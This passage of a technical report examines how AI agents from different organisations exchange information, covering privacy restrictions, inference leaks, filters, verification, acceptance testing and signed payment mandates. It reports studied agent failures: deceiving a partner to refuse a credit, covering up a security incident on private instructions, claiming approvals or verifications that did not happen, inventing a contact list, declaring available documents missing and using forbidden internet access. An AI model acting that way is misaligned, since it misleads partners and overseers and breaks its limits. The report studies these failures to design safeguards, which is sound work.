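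| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

With the 25-word limit, the three models left out between 25 and 39 per cent of the markers altogether, but no necessary facts. A larger flagship model did no better, scoring 0.526 for markers and 0.983 for facts. Statements about a private source scored lowest, at 0.285 for GPT-5-mini and 0.075 for DeepSeek, while limits on the audience scored above 0.8 with both.

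Wang and colleagues tested whether restrictions score low because models treat them as background comments. Labelling the same text "instructions" instead of "context" changed the scores by no more than 0.072 in either direction. The scenarios are artificial and average only 29 words, so the team repeated the measurement on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a test that other researchers built. Restrictions scored 0.47 in ordinary free-text summaries and 0.28 in compressed ones, while facts stayed above 0.94. The original scenarios therefore probably understate the problem.

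### How the wording of a restriction affects leaks

A restriction that stays attached to the data can still fail if it is vague. Wang and colleagues gave agents a sensitive fact and asked them to write for readers who should not learn it, varying only the wording of the restriction. For each wording, each model produced 48 outputs, covering 12 scenarios with four kinds of request. The first number in each cell counts outputs that contained the forbidden phrase or a known variant. The number in brackets comes from a model that also looked for paraphrases.

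| Restriction | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 (48) | 38 (47) | 35 (48) |
| "Use discretion" | 35 (44) | 24 (36) | 18 (31) |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 (10) | 5 (6) | 2 (1) |
| "X is confidential" | 2 (8) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 (2) | 2 (1) | 1 (2) |

The instruction "use discretion" gives the reader nothing definite to do, and it protected little. But even a polite request not to disclose the sensitive fact prevented most leaks. When a conversation contained no restriction, agents seldom added one. Only three of 40 summaries of such conversations added any wording to protect the fact.

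The researchers also tried a typed restriction, which has its own field in an agreed format. Each fact had a list of permitted audiences, which was empty for sensitive facts. The researchers told the agents to mention a fact only if their reader was on its list. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 outputs each, and Qwen leaked four times.

The researchers had filled in these lists from the known right answers, so they also tested lists with mistakes. With 5 per cent of the labels wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek three times. With 30 per cent wrong, the models leaked 11 and 15 times, and task success fell to about 91 and 87 per cent because some of the mistakes hid facts that the reader needed. Reversing the meaning of the labels produced 44 and 38 leaks, about as many as with no restriction. Even misspelling the name of the field led to 23 and 18 leaks.

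A clear sentence worked about as well as the correct list in these tests, with at most one leak in 48 for each model. When a model has to read and obey the restriction, testing can only establish how often either form protects the fact, not guarantee that it will. The list's advantage is that ordinary software can read it too. Before the model receives a message, a program could remove every fact the next reader isn't allowed to see, and it could reject a message with a misspelled field.

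Restrictions can also disappear over several hops. In a three-hop test with 12 scenarios, each agent saw only what the previous one had produced. When agents recalled only part of that text, the score for markers fell by 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek between the first and third hops. When they received all of it, the fall was small enough to be due to chance. The number of leaks did not rise steadily, because later agents sometimes dropped the sensitive fact along with its restriction. An organisation that checks only the final output could therefore see few leaks and wrongly conclude that its restrictions had survived.

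A sender cannot enforce a restriction on a message once it has reached another organisation. The clinic's software can attach a list of permitted readers, but only the insurer's software can apply that list on the insurer's node. The clinic has to rely on a contract requiring the insurer to apply it, or leave the restricted fact out of the message.

### Harmless answers that add up

Restrictions attach to single facts, but several unrestricted facts can together reveal a private one. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One can match customer numbers to names, another knows which medical products each customer bought, and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. They can then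 infer that he is probably worried about his heart, which none of the agents disclosed.

Repeated questions to one agent can have the same effect. For example, an employer's agent might be allowed to ask an occupational health service for totals but not for names.

1. It asks how many of the company's 12 drivers have had treatment for back pain. The answer is 4.
2. It asks the same about 11 of the drivers, leaving out Marina. The answer is 3.
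3. It subtracts, and learns that Marina has had treatment.

A rule against answering questions about fewer than ten people would allow both questions. Software that compares each question with earlier ones could refuse the second, but the employer's agent might be able to ask the drivers' insurer that question instead, and then neither organisation would see both.

Patil and colleagues tested defences in 119 scenarios. Some led to a sensitive conclusion and others to a harmless one that also required several agents' answers. The questioning agent started with a correct plan for combining the answers, so the tests measured whether the other agents would stop it. The ranges cover three models, Qwen3-32B, Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-5:

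| How the agents decided whether to answer | Sensitive conclusions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning from their own data | 31.1–70.5% | 63.6–68.9% |
| Reasoning about what the questioner already knew and wanted | 88.8–96.6% | 52.9–61.6% |
| Pooling their question histories, with any one agent able to refuse | 86.5–89.9% | 66.3–70.2% |

With a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions, GPT-5 blocked 92.1 per cent of the sensitive conclusions and still completed 64.0 per cent of the harmless tasks. The same information helped the other two models much less. Pooling the histories is more complicated. It gave the best balance for Gemini, but companies would find it awkward because each would have to tell the others what its partners had been asking.

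### How well agents choose what to tell whom

This would matter less if agents could be trusted to judge what to disclose. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured that ability in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents. Each agent had some facts it could tell everyone, some it could share only in private messages and some it had to keep secret. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer planned redundancies, and the personnel officer was not allowed to reveal that one employee was on protected leave.

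The overall score combines four things: sharing the permitted facts with the right agents, asking the right agent for missing ones, getting the information quickly and avoiding serious privacy violations. It is a geometric mean, so speed cannot make up for leaking secrets. GPT-5, the best of six models, scored 62 per cent. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had a serious violation rate of 9.9 per cent and an overall score of 15 per cent. A prompt that made it track what the other agents believed reduced serious violations to 2.7 per cent but did not eliminate them, and its overall score rose to 40 per cent. Newer models may do better.

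Long conversations add to the risk. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that each served several users at once, and found that privacy violations increased as the exchange went on. If an insurer's agent is allowed to ask follow-up questions, it will get better information, but the clinic's agent will have more chances to disclose too much.

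### Protections in order of strength

The protections below run from the one that depends least on a model's behaviour to the one that depends on it most.

| Protection | What software can guarantee | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the agent the data | The agent cannot disclose a fact it has no way to obtain | It cannot mention an unforeseen fact that matters |
| A filter outside the model | Every message goes through the filter, which removes what it recognises | It may remove facts that the receiver needs |
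| Typed restrictions | Labels travel unchanged, and a program can act on them | Someone has to label each fact, and wrong labels can hide necessary ones |
| Instructions | Nothing | Often small, but a cautious agent also refuses harmless requests |

**Withholding data.** The prototype's clinic agent reads a file with patients' names and birth dates, although it needs neither to write its message. If software gave the agent only the clinical details and the token, no prompt or mistake could make it look up a name. However, an agent that sees only the knee data cannot mention a fact nobody expected it to need, such as the patient's kidney disease. A clinic can reduce this problem by letting the agent request one further part of the record, with a person approving each request.

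In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) present a filter that finds protected values in a message, checks whether the recipient may have each one, and encrypts, replaces or rewrites those it may not. They tested it in 485 scenarios where an agent entitled to some information could pass it to another agent that was not. Without a filter, 96.7 per cent of the protected values reached a recipient that should not have had them. The filter cut this to 29.25 per cent and kept 94.1 per cent of the permitted disclosures. Removing every protected value regardless of the recipient cut leaks slightly further, to 28.3 per cent, but kept only 20.5 per cent of the permitted disclosures.

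Checking the recipient therefore preserved far more useful information with almost the same protection. Of the remaining leaks, 95.5 per cent occurred because the filter missed the value. Detection is hard in free text because agents paraphrase. Wang and colleagues used software to delete listed phrases from summaries, and none of those phrases appeared in the 288 final outputs from either of their two main models. But one output that no longer mentioned a lost job still contained a request not to share the person's "employment status". Two outside reviewers both found leaks of this sort in 10 of 130 outputs. Filters are most dependable for values with a fixed form, such as patient numbers.

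Typed restrictions are worth the effort for the few facts that would do real harm if the wrong people saw them. The organisation that holds the record should assign the labels, because an agent that infers them from a summary may miss a restriction the summary left out. If a label is missing, the software should withhold the fact until a person decides whether to share it.

Wang and colleagues tested six prompts and formats without any outside enforcement. The final outputs leaked data in 58 of 288 cases with GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 with DeepSeek, while the agents completed nearly all their tasks. When the agents were instructed to include only the minimum, none of DeepSeek's 48 outputs leaked, but eight of GPT-5-mini's did. Instructions are easy to add and reduce leaks, so every arrangement should include them, but no organisation should rely on them alone for data that it must not disclose.

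### What differential privacy would add

Vaughan and Vaughan suggest differential privacy for summaries as future work. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. A procedure *M* has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outputs *S*,

P[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · P[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

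A small ε means the output would have been almost as likely without that person's record. Adding random noise is the usual way to achieve this for a total.

This would help with the question about the drivers. With ε = 0.5, the health service would add noise that changes the total by 2 on average. Marina's record affects only the first answer, and that answer can change the odds that she had treatment by a factor of at most *e*^0.5, about 1.65. An employer who had thought the chance was 50 per cent could not raise that estimate above 62 per cent, even with full knowledge of the other 11 drivers. An error of 2 makes a total of 4 nearly useless but hardly matters in a total of 4,000.

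The protection weakens with each answer. After 20 separately randomised answers to the first question, the limit on the change in odds would be a factor of *e*^10, or about 22,000, so the service has to cap the number of answers. If the insurer also holds Marina's data and answers questions about her, the two organisations have to coordinate on a joint cap.

Differential privacy does not suit the clinic's message, which is about one patient and is useful only if it depends on that patient's record. Suppose the clinic randomises its answer when asked whether the patient has completed physiotherapy. At ε = 1 the answer would be wrong 27 per cent of the time, which is too often for a coverage decision. At ε = 5 it would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but would reveal the fact almost as surely as a plain answer. A variant called metric differential privacy hides small differences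 between values better than large ones, so an age of 57 might become 59. That is acceptable where an approximate value is enough, but it can reverse a decision that depends on a threshold such as six weeks.

Differential privacy is also hard to guarantee for free text, because it requires a known limit on how much the patient's record can change the probability of any possible message. Asking a model to write vaguely does not set that limit. A method that did set one at a small ε would have to make any given message almost equally likely for very different patients, so the recipient would learn little about the case. Organisations can use differential privacy for statistics about many people, but for a single case they will protect the patient better by sending fewer facts.

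## Questioning, checking and testing another organisation's agent

When an organisation receives only the few facts that a decision needs, it cannot see the information behind them. It has to rely on its agent to ask for what is missing and to question what looks wrong. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines how well agents do this, based on more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different principals. Researchers at the software company Salesforce led the study.

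### Separate files, separate principals

The runs covered 488 scenarios in eight kinds of work. In nearly half, a lead agent had to write a legal document from papers that it and up to four other agents held. The rest dealt with matters such as customer records, software releases, security incidents, sales and contract negotiations. Some agents shared a goal, and others had partly or wholly opposed interests.

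Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed software environment with private documents, tools and passwords. Every agent could list the other agents and their advertised abilities, send messages and wait for replies. The lead agent could also submit the final result. The models were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and xAI's Grok 4.6. Each company's models ran in a different harness, which is the software that runs an agent's loop and gives it tools.

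Shekkizhar and colleagues separately scored what each agent did in its container, whether the final result was correct, and how each agent behaved in its messages. By comparing these records, they could tell when an agent's claim contradicted the evidence in its own container. They sorted the failures into 20 types in four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation (5 types) | An agent does not find out what a partner can do, or does not pass on necessary work | A coordinator received a legal record that capped a customer's price increases, but never sent it to the agent that updated the customer's file |
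| Grounding and consistency (5) | An agent has a wrong idea of what a partner holds, or two agents file records that disagree | Two agents investigating one security incident filed different causes for it |
| Verification (4) | An agent relies on an unchecked claim, or sees a contradiction and does nothing | A coordinator filed a result based on news reports that its partners had quoted, without opening any of them |
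| Conduct and fidelity (6) | An agent breaks its principal's instructions or the rules of the exchange | A contract specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no approval |

### Documents declared missing

In one legal scenario, the lead agent had to prepare a fee letter. It had two documents and a directory of three other agents. It contacted none of them and reported that the commitment letter and other papers "were not available for review", although the communications analyst had the commitment letter. In another scenario, the lead had to check a zoning report against a town's planning rules. It wrote that nobody had supplied the rules, although the only other agent in the scenario had their text, and it took the rules from the report it was supposed to be checking.

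The wording of the task largely determined whether a lead asked for help. Leads tended to contact their partners when the assignment named the documents each partner held, and tended not to when they had to notice the gap themselves. OpenAI's models sent no messages in 46 of the runs they led, and the lead did not mention the listed agents in any of those runs. There were exceptions, such as one lead that noticed its assignment referred to eight documents, found only four, and asked a partner whether it had the others.

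A partner can also be wrong about what access it has. In a set of questions about recent news, one agent was the only member of its team with internet access. Its browsing tool refused two requests, so it told the others it had no access, and the team failed. It had never tried the command line, which another agent in the same role used to find the right answer.

Other leads asked for information but did not wait until it arrived. One wrote to two of its three specialists about market-share figures, and the specialists began to message one another. The lead waited four times, then filed its report. The specialist that held the main expert study could then no longer deliver its assessment. Leads filed too early in a larger share of runs as the number of agents grew, because more requests were still open at any moment. The agents also could not tell whether a partner was still working or had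 stalled.

### Contradictions noticed and then ignored

In a dispute over an online order, a marketplace's agent had to decide what to do with $428 it was holding. The seller's agent gave a tracking number and said the parcel had reached a postcode matching the order. The buyer's agent gave a different tracking number and a carrier's notice that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The marketplace's agent noticed that the tracking numbers differed and refused to pay the seller. It also refused to refund the buyer, because its rules allowed a refund only if the postcode in the seller's record differed from the one on the order. The postcodes did differ, with 10001 in the seller's record and 94110 on the order. The marketplace's agent had accepted the seller's agent's claim that they matched instead of asking for the postcode and checking it against the order.

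In a security incident, an analyst's records showed that an attacker had used the server vpn-gw-2. The lead agent, which had private instructions to cover up the facts, had isolated vpn-gw-1 instead. The analyst objected and asked the lead to isolate vpn-gw-2, but the lead refused. The analyst explained the problem in its written account but entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated server. That entry is arguably accurate, but a program that read only that field could not detect that vpn-gw-2 was still connected.

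*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 68 of the faulty runs it analyses (72 per cent), evidence of the error was available before the damage appeared. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

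Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a document again, or queried a source again, to test a partner's factual claim, though agents occasionally repeated a calculation. The separate containers often made it impossible to fetch a partner's document. In the transcripts, agents did compare claims with their own records and ask partners to explain the differences, but they did not obtain independent evidence.

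The study may also have missed some failures, because analysis agents did much of the tagging, although people checked the tags that mattered most. Each company's models ran in only one harness, so the results cannot separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore make claims about which failures occur, but not about how often.

Agents did run checks where the rules of a scenario required them. Before one software release, two agents had to compare the outputs of a trained model, and the comparison failed with a largest difference of 13.77. The agents rebuilt and resubmitted the model until the difference was zero, and the release went ahead only after that.

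### Why the final scores looked good

Many of these failures barely affected the score for the final result. The fee letter scored 0.74 out of 1, the zoning report 0.91, and the market-share report 0.95.

In the clearest case, two agents negotiated compensation for service failures. The vendor's agent had instructions to keep its findings about the cause of one incident confidential. To justify refusing a credit, it told the client's agent that a traffic pattern on the client's side had triggered an emergency rollback. The two agents then filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks, five for each side. The checks covered matters such as whether the amounts agreed, whether the vendor had authority to offer its credit and whether the settlement dealt with the main outage, but none covered the agents' messages.

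A language model that judged conduct separately gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 for disclosure, where a higher score means a worse leak. In a commercial lease negotiation, the seller's agent revealed its principal's $350,000 reservation price, the limit it was supposed to keep secret, and scored 9. That deal also passed every check on its result.

Scores for a joint result can mislead in other ways. The legal scoring counted how many required points the final document covered, so a lead could do well by writing a long document without any help. Replacing the lead changed the scores, but replacing the specialists made little difference. The team answered one news question correctly because one agent used its model supplier's search service, although no agent was supposed to have internet access. In 73 of 175 valid contracts, the two sides' records matched but a different deal would have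 given them more value in total.

Each organisation should therefore score its own agent against its own instructions, and look at the messages as well as the result. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) also recommends judging both.

### What newer models change

Some newer models contact their partners without being told to. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (November 2026), Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues gave five copies of a model the same eight mathematical puzzles. The copies worked separately, and each could make only a few measurements per puzzle. Their instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not ask them to cooperate.

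Copies of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon posted about 35, 28 and 29 messages per run, and their scores rose, with Argon's rising most, from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1. Opus 5.5 posted nothing. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its partner's agent will ask for help, even if its own agent does. The experiment does not show whether these models check claims, because the agents had no reason to mislead one another and every measurement was exact.

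Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test. An agent used reports from four sources to make decisions such as choosing a route, and one source lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Comparing reports would not help the insurer in the clinic prototype, because the insurer has only one source of facts about the patient's knee.

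Agents also differ in how often they admit that a question has no answer. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) asked agents about simulated workplace projects. In 48 of the questions, the answer did not exist or the question assumed something false, and the agent had to say so and give the right reason. Gemini 4 Argon did this 90 per cent of the time, as did people who could use AI tools. The rate was 75 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 54 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's models often gave a specific answer first and mentioned only at the end that it rested on a different premise. A receiving agent that kept only the first sentence of such a reply would record a false answer.

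### A procedure for asking and checking

Organisations can build the questions and checks into the arrangement, so that they depend less on either side's model.

The clinic and the insurer should each list the records they can answer questions about, and each agent's instructions should include its partner's list. Software can use the same list to block a final result until the agent has asked every partner whose records the case needs, and each has either answered or missed a deadline. This guarantees that the agent sends a question, but the question may still be a poor one.

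**An agent should ask for the value, its source and its date.** The insurer's agent should ask how many weeks of physiotherapy the record shows, which entry shows it and when someone made that entry. If it asks only whether the patient meets the requirement, it gets the same kind of answer the marketplace's agent got about the postcode. It should also ask for the facts before an opinion, because He and colleagues found that comments attached to the facts could mislead even an agent that had every fact.

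**A question should allow "I do not have this" as an answer.** A question that assumes a record exists can lead an agent to invent one. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, an experiment in which several agents share a group chat and files. In 2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

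A reply form should separate three reasons for a missing answer, because each calls for a different next step:

- The partner has no such record, so the agent should ask someone else or treat the fact as unknown.
- The partner could not retrieve the record, so its software should try another route, as the agent with the blocked browser should have done.
- The partner has the record but may not share it, so the agent should ask a narrower question or involve a person.

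**Let software check whatever it can.** The right check depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A total, a length of time or a match | Obtain the underlying values and recompute | Whether the values are right |
| A fact that the receiver also holds | Compare it with the receiver's record | Which record is right if they differ |
| A fact that only the partner holds | Query a narrow lookup that the partner's software answers from its records | Whether the partner's record is right and complete |
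| An event, such as an approval or a passed test | Ask for a signed record of it | Whether it still holds |
| A judgement, such as "appropriate now" | Confirm that it cites guidance that exists | Whether the judgement is sound |

The narrow lookup suits the clinic well. The insurer's software would send a patient's token and receive the number of weeks of physiotherapy, so no model would have to copy the number, and the rest of the file would stay at the clinic.

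For claims about events, *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes messages that include supporting evidence. A service outside the agent's control records the agent's actions in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The agent attaches signed entries from that log to its claims, and the receiver's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven. In Ghosh's own benchmark, this method accepted 10 of 712 false messages, while plain A2A, which has no such check, accepted all of them. In all 10, the sender cited a software test that had passed, although the code had since changed and failed.

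The method cannot prove that something is absent, because the sender chooses which entries to show. If a clinic says a patient has no recorded allergies, the insurer still has to trust the clinic. The receiver also has to trust the signing service. Between companies, the sender's own organisation might run that service, so the signature would protect against a faulty agent but not against a dishonest company.

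**Software should hold back a result while the agent's record shows a conflict that could change it**, as in the method that Shan and colleagues tested. Someone also has to resolve the conflict. The marketplace's agent held the money but never asked the seller for the postcode, so the buyer got no refund. Each type of conflict needs a prepared question and a person who takes over if the answer does not settle it.

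### How many runs an acceptance test needs

Before the system handles real cases, the organisations should measure how often the whole procedure works. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the system does complete 300 runs without a failure, the organisations can therefore put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on its failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

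The general limit after *n* clean runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. If there are failures, the same limit requires more runs:

| Failures seen | Runs needed for a limit of 5% | Runs needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These figures are exact, so they are slightly higher than those from the approximate rule for testing glossary terms, which requires 52 clean cases for a limit of 5 per cent.

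A system will pass reliably only if its failure rate is well below the limit. One that fails 0.5 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Allowing two failures in 628 runs raises its chance of passing to 39 per cent. The organisations should choose the number of runs and permitted failures before they start. If they add runs after each failure until the total looks acceptable, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer applies.

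The runs must also be independent. Thirty invented patients with ten versions of each request make 300 runs, but all ten versions for one patient may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and 30 cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, has the same problem because many of its tasks share a scenario, so it bases its error margins on the 146 scenarios rather than the individual tasks. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the clinic and the insurer need about 300 different patients, with the same mix of easy and difficult cases as in real work.

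Grading errors weaken the result too. On SlackBench, a language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders on 95.8 per cent of 264 judgements. That is good enough to rank models, but a disagreement rate of 4 per cent is high when the aim is to detect a failure rate of 1 per cent. If a grader overlooks one real failure in five, 300 apparently clean runs can only support an upper limit of 1.24 per cent on the failure rate. Software should grade everything that has an exact answer, such as the decision and the rule it cites. People should read every doubtful run and a random sample of the passes.

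### What the test should include

Ordinary cases show how often the system works when nothing unusual happens. The failures in the Salesforce-led study also call for cases in which something does:

| Test | Runs | What the testers change | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 300 | Nothing | The right decision, matching records on both sides and no restricted fact in any message |
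| Rewordings | 60 | The wording of the request | The right decision, after asking every partner that holds a necessary fact |
| Removed facts | 60 | They delete a deciding fact from the sender's records | "I do not have this" or a request for more information, and no invented value |
| Planted errors | 60 | They replace a value with a wrong one that the receiver can check | The receiver questions the value, and the decision waits |
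| Silent partners | 60 | They delay or drop a reply, or block one of the partner's tools | No result before the deadline, then a handover to a person |

Each set of 60 clean runs puts an upper limit of 4.9 per cent on the failure rate for that kind of problem. The 540 runs cannot be pooled to get a tighter limit, because success with ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the agent handles silent partners.

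The rewordings should include requests that do not mention the partner. "Does this patient's plan cover a knee injection?" is a harder test than "Ask the specialist whether an injection is appropriate, then check the plan", because the insurer's agent has to work out that it needs the specialist.

Some planted errors, such as eight weeks of physiotherapy in place of four, contradict nothing that the receiver can see. No model can catch these from the message alone, so they test whether the software lookup works. Testers should also try false complaints. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which an agent is told that its correct work caused a fault, but has no access to the evidence that would show otherwise. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the evidence. In the clinic's case, the insurer's agent would insist that the patient's physiotherapy record is wrong,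 and the clinic's agent should ask why before it changes anything. Planted instructions, which are meant to control an agent and not just misinform it, need separate tests.

As in the trial of a planned message, the testers should distinguish between failing to pass on the deciding fact and failing to use it. Imel and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI facilitator got groups of people to share more information, but their decisions did not improve.

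Like the glossary test, these tests need repeating when either organisation changes its model or instructions, and also when it changes its harness. On SlackBench's unanswerable questions, the score in Anthropic's Claude Code harness rose from 21 per cent with Opus 4.6 to 60 per cent with Opus 4.7. But a newer model can score lower. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 scored 19 per cent and the older GPT-5.4 scored 22 per cent, although GPT-5.5 did better on the benchmark as a whole. Scores also varied by harness for the same model, with Opus 4.6 ranging from 12 to 21 per cent across three harnesses.

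A partner may change its agent's model without saying so. The contract can require notice, and running a few invented test cases each day can reveal an unannounced change. If a new model raised the failure rate to 10 per cent, ten test cases a day would produce at least one failure within three days about 95 per cent of the time.

### What needs joint testing

Each organisation can do part of this work alone. The clinic can check whether its messages contain the necessary facts and use scripted replies to see how its agent handles silence, errors and false complaints. It can also build a simulated insurer. Reid and colleagues suggest this when no joint test is possible, but warn that the results are less valid because they depend on guesses about the partner's agent. The simulated insurer should use a different model from the clinic's. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that copies of one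 model may share habits that help them coordinate, so a test between copies could miss misunderstandings that would arise with the real insurer.

Other questions need both organisations' real agents:

- whether the insurer's agent consults the specialist when it should
- whether one side's deadline expires before the other side normally replies
- whether the records that the two sides file agree
- whether the whole system recovers from a fault or makes it worse

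Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement between the organisations require joint tests in a shared environment that resembles real use, with the results available to every party. The first tests should involve few agents and few permitted actions, and the organisations can add more of both as the results justify it.

Confidentiality needs care in a joint test because an outside grader may not know what is secret. In the $24,000 settlement, a reader without the vendor's instructions would have seen only a helpful explanation of the incident. Each organisation should therefore put invented secrets in its own test records, keep the list private and, after every run, search the partner's copy of the messages for those secrets.

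## Deciding when a message may trigger a binding action

A wrong result that is harmless in a test can cost money when software acts on it. An action is binding if it commits a principal to someone else and the principal cannot undo it alone. Placing an order, paying an invoice and granting cover for a treatment are binding. Before acting on a message in this way, software must establish who sent the message, whether the sender had permission to make the commitment, and whether that permission still holds. The text can't prove any of this, since anyone could write the same words.

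### Identity and authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what they may do. In one of its examples, a hospital's agent sends treatment details to an insurer's agent. If the two can't authenticate each other, an impostor could submit fraudulent claims in the hospital's name, and the insurer's agent might reject genuine claims as suspected fraud.

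The access keys in the clinic prototype solve part of this problem. A message that arrives with the clinic's key comes from someone who holds that key, presumably the clinic. But the key doesn't show whether the clinic's agent may accept an offer or promise a payment, just as a hospital email address doesn't show whether the sender is a porter or a finance director who can sign contracts.

### A limit that changes during a negotiation

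Reid and colleagues give the example of a buying agent whose principal cuts its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. Software checks the agent's authority only once, at the start. With invented times and an invented price, the case might run like this:

| Time | Event | Limit in the principal's records | Limit the agent is using |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | Software checks the agent's authority, and talks begin | $20,000 | $20,000 |
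| 9.20 | A manager cuts the limit | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 9.40 | The agent accepts an offer of $15,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 9.45 | The supplier sets the goods aside and turns away another buyer | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody lied, and the supplier had no way to see the change. A second check just before the order would have caught the problem here, but a manager could still cut the limit between that check and the order. To prevent that, the system that stores the limit has to check it and set the money aside in one indivisible step. If the cut comes first, the order fails; otherwise, the cut applies only to later orders.

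*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol in which software checks, each time someone relies on an agent's authority, that the evidence for it is still current. The software then reserves the amount against the agent's limits and issues a credential that works only once. The reservation also protects a principal whose agent runs several negotiations at once. If the total limit is $10,000, two $6,000 orders would each pass when checked separately. If the first order reserves its amount, only $4,000 remains and the second fails.

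A supplier that cannot query the buyer's records can require credentials that expire quickly. If each credential lasts 15 minutes and the buyer's software applies the current limit to each new one, an old limit can remain in effect for at most 15 minutes after the buyer lowers it.

### Delegation credentials and signed mandates

These credentials depend on digital signatures. The signer's software computes a signature from the exact text and a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single digit of the text makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that the signer had the right to make the promise.

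South and colleagues propose a signed credential that identifies the agent and the person it acts for, and lists what the agent may do and within what limits. They build it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar. A service that receives the credential can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, identify the person the agent acts for, and check whether the agent has permission for the action it requests.

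They contrast this with putting a card number and a budget in an agent's prompt, where the limit holds only as long as the model follows it. A booking service that stores the card can enforce the limit in software. The credential can also describe what an agent can't do. In another of their examples, a medical portal gives a text-only agent a patient's full record, including a video that the agent can't process. If the credential listed this limitation, the portal could send the video to a person for review.

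Signed authority has developed furthest in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses signed statements of permission called mandates. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 as a basis for new standards. The updated version, 0.2, supports purchases with no person present, FIDO Alliance reports. AP2's *Agent Authorization* and the main specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describe how such a purchase works:

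1. The shopping agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain constraints such as the acceptable items and merchants, an expiry time and the agent's public key.
2. A trusted screen, which must not run on a language model, shows the mandates to the user. Once the user approves them, the user's credential or the agent's provider signs them.
3. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
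4. The agent creates two "closed" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the checkout, so it works only for that checkout. The agent signs both with its own key.
5. The merchant's software checks the purchase mandate, and the software of the company that provides the payment details checks the payment mandate. If either meets a constraint it doesn't recognise, it must refuse.
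6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

Every check must run in ordinary code, even if the company uses a language model elsewhere. This makes the constraints an enforced property of the purchase, provided that the companies follow the specification and keep their keys safe. The mandates still leave several questions open:

| Subject | What valid mandates establish | What they leave open |
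|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user's credential or the agent's provider signed these constraints | Whether the user understood them |
| Purchase | The checkout satisfies the constraints | Whether the goods match their description or suit the user |
| Time | The mandates have not expired | Whether the user has changed their mind |
| The agent's choice | The agent's key signed this checkout | Whether false or planted information influenced the choice |

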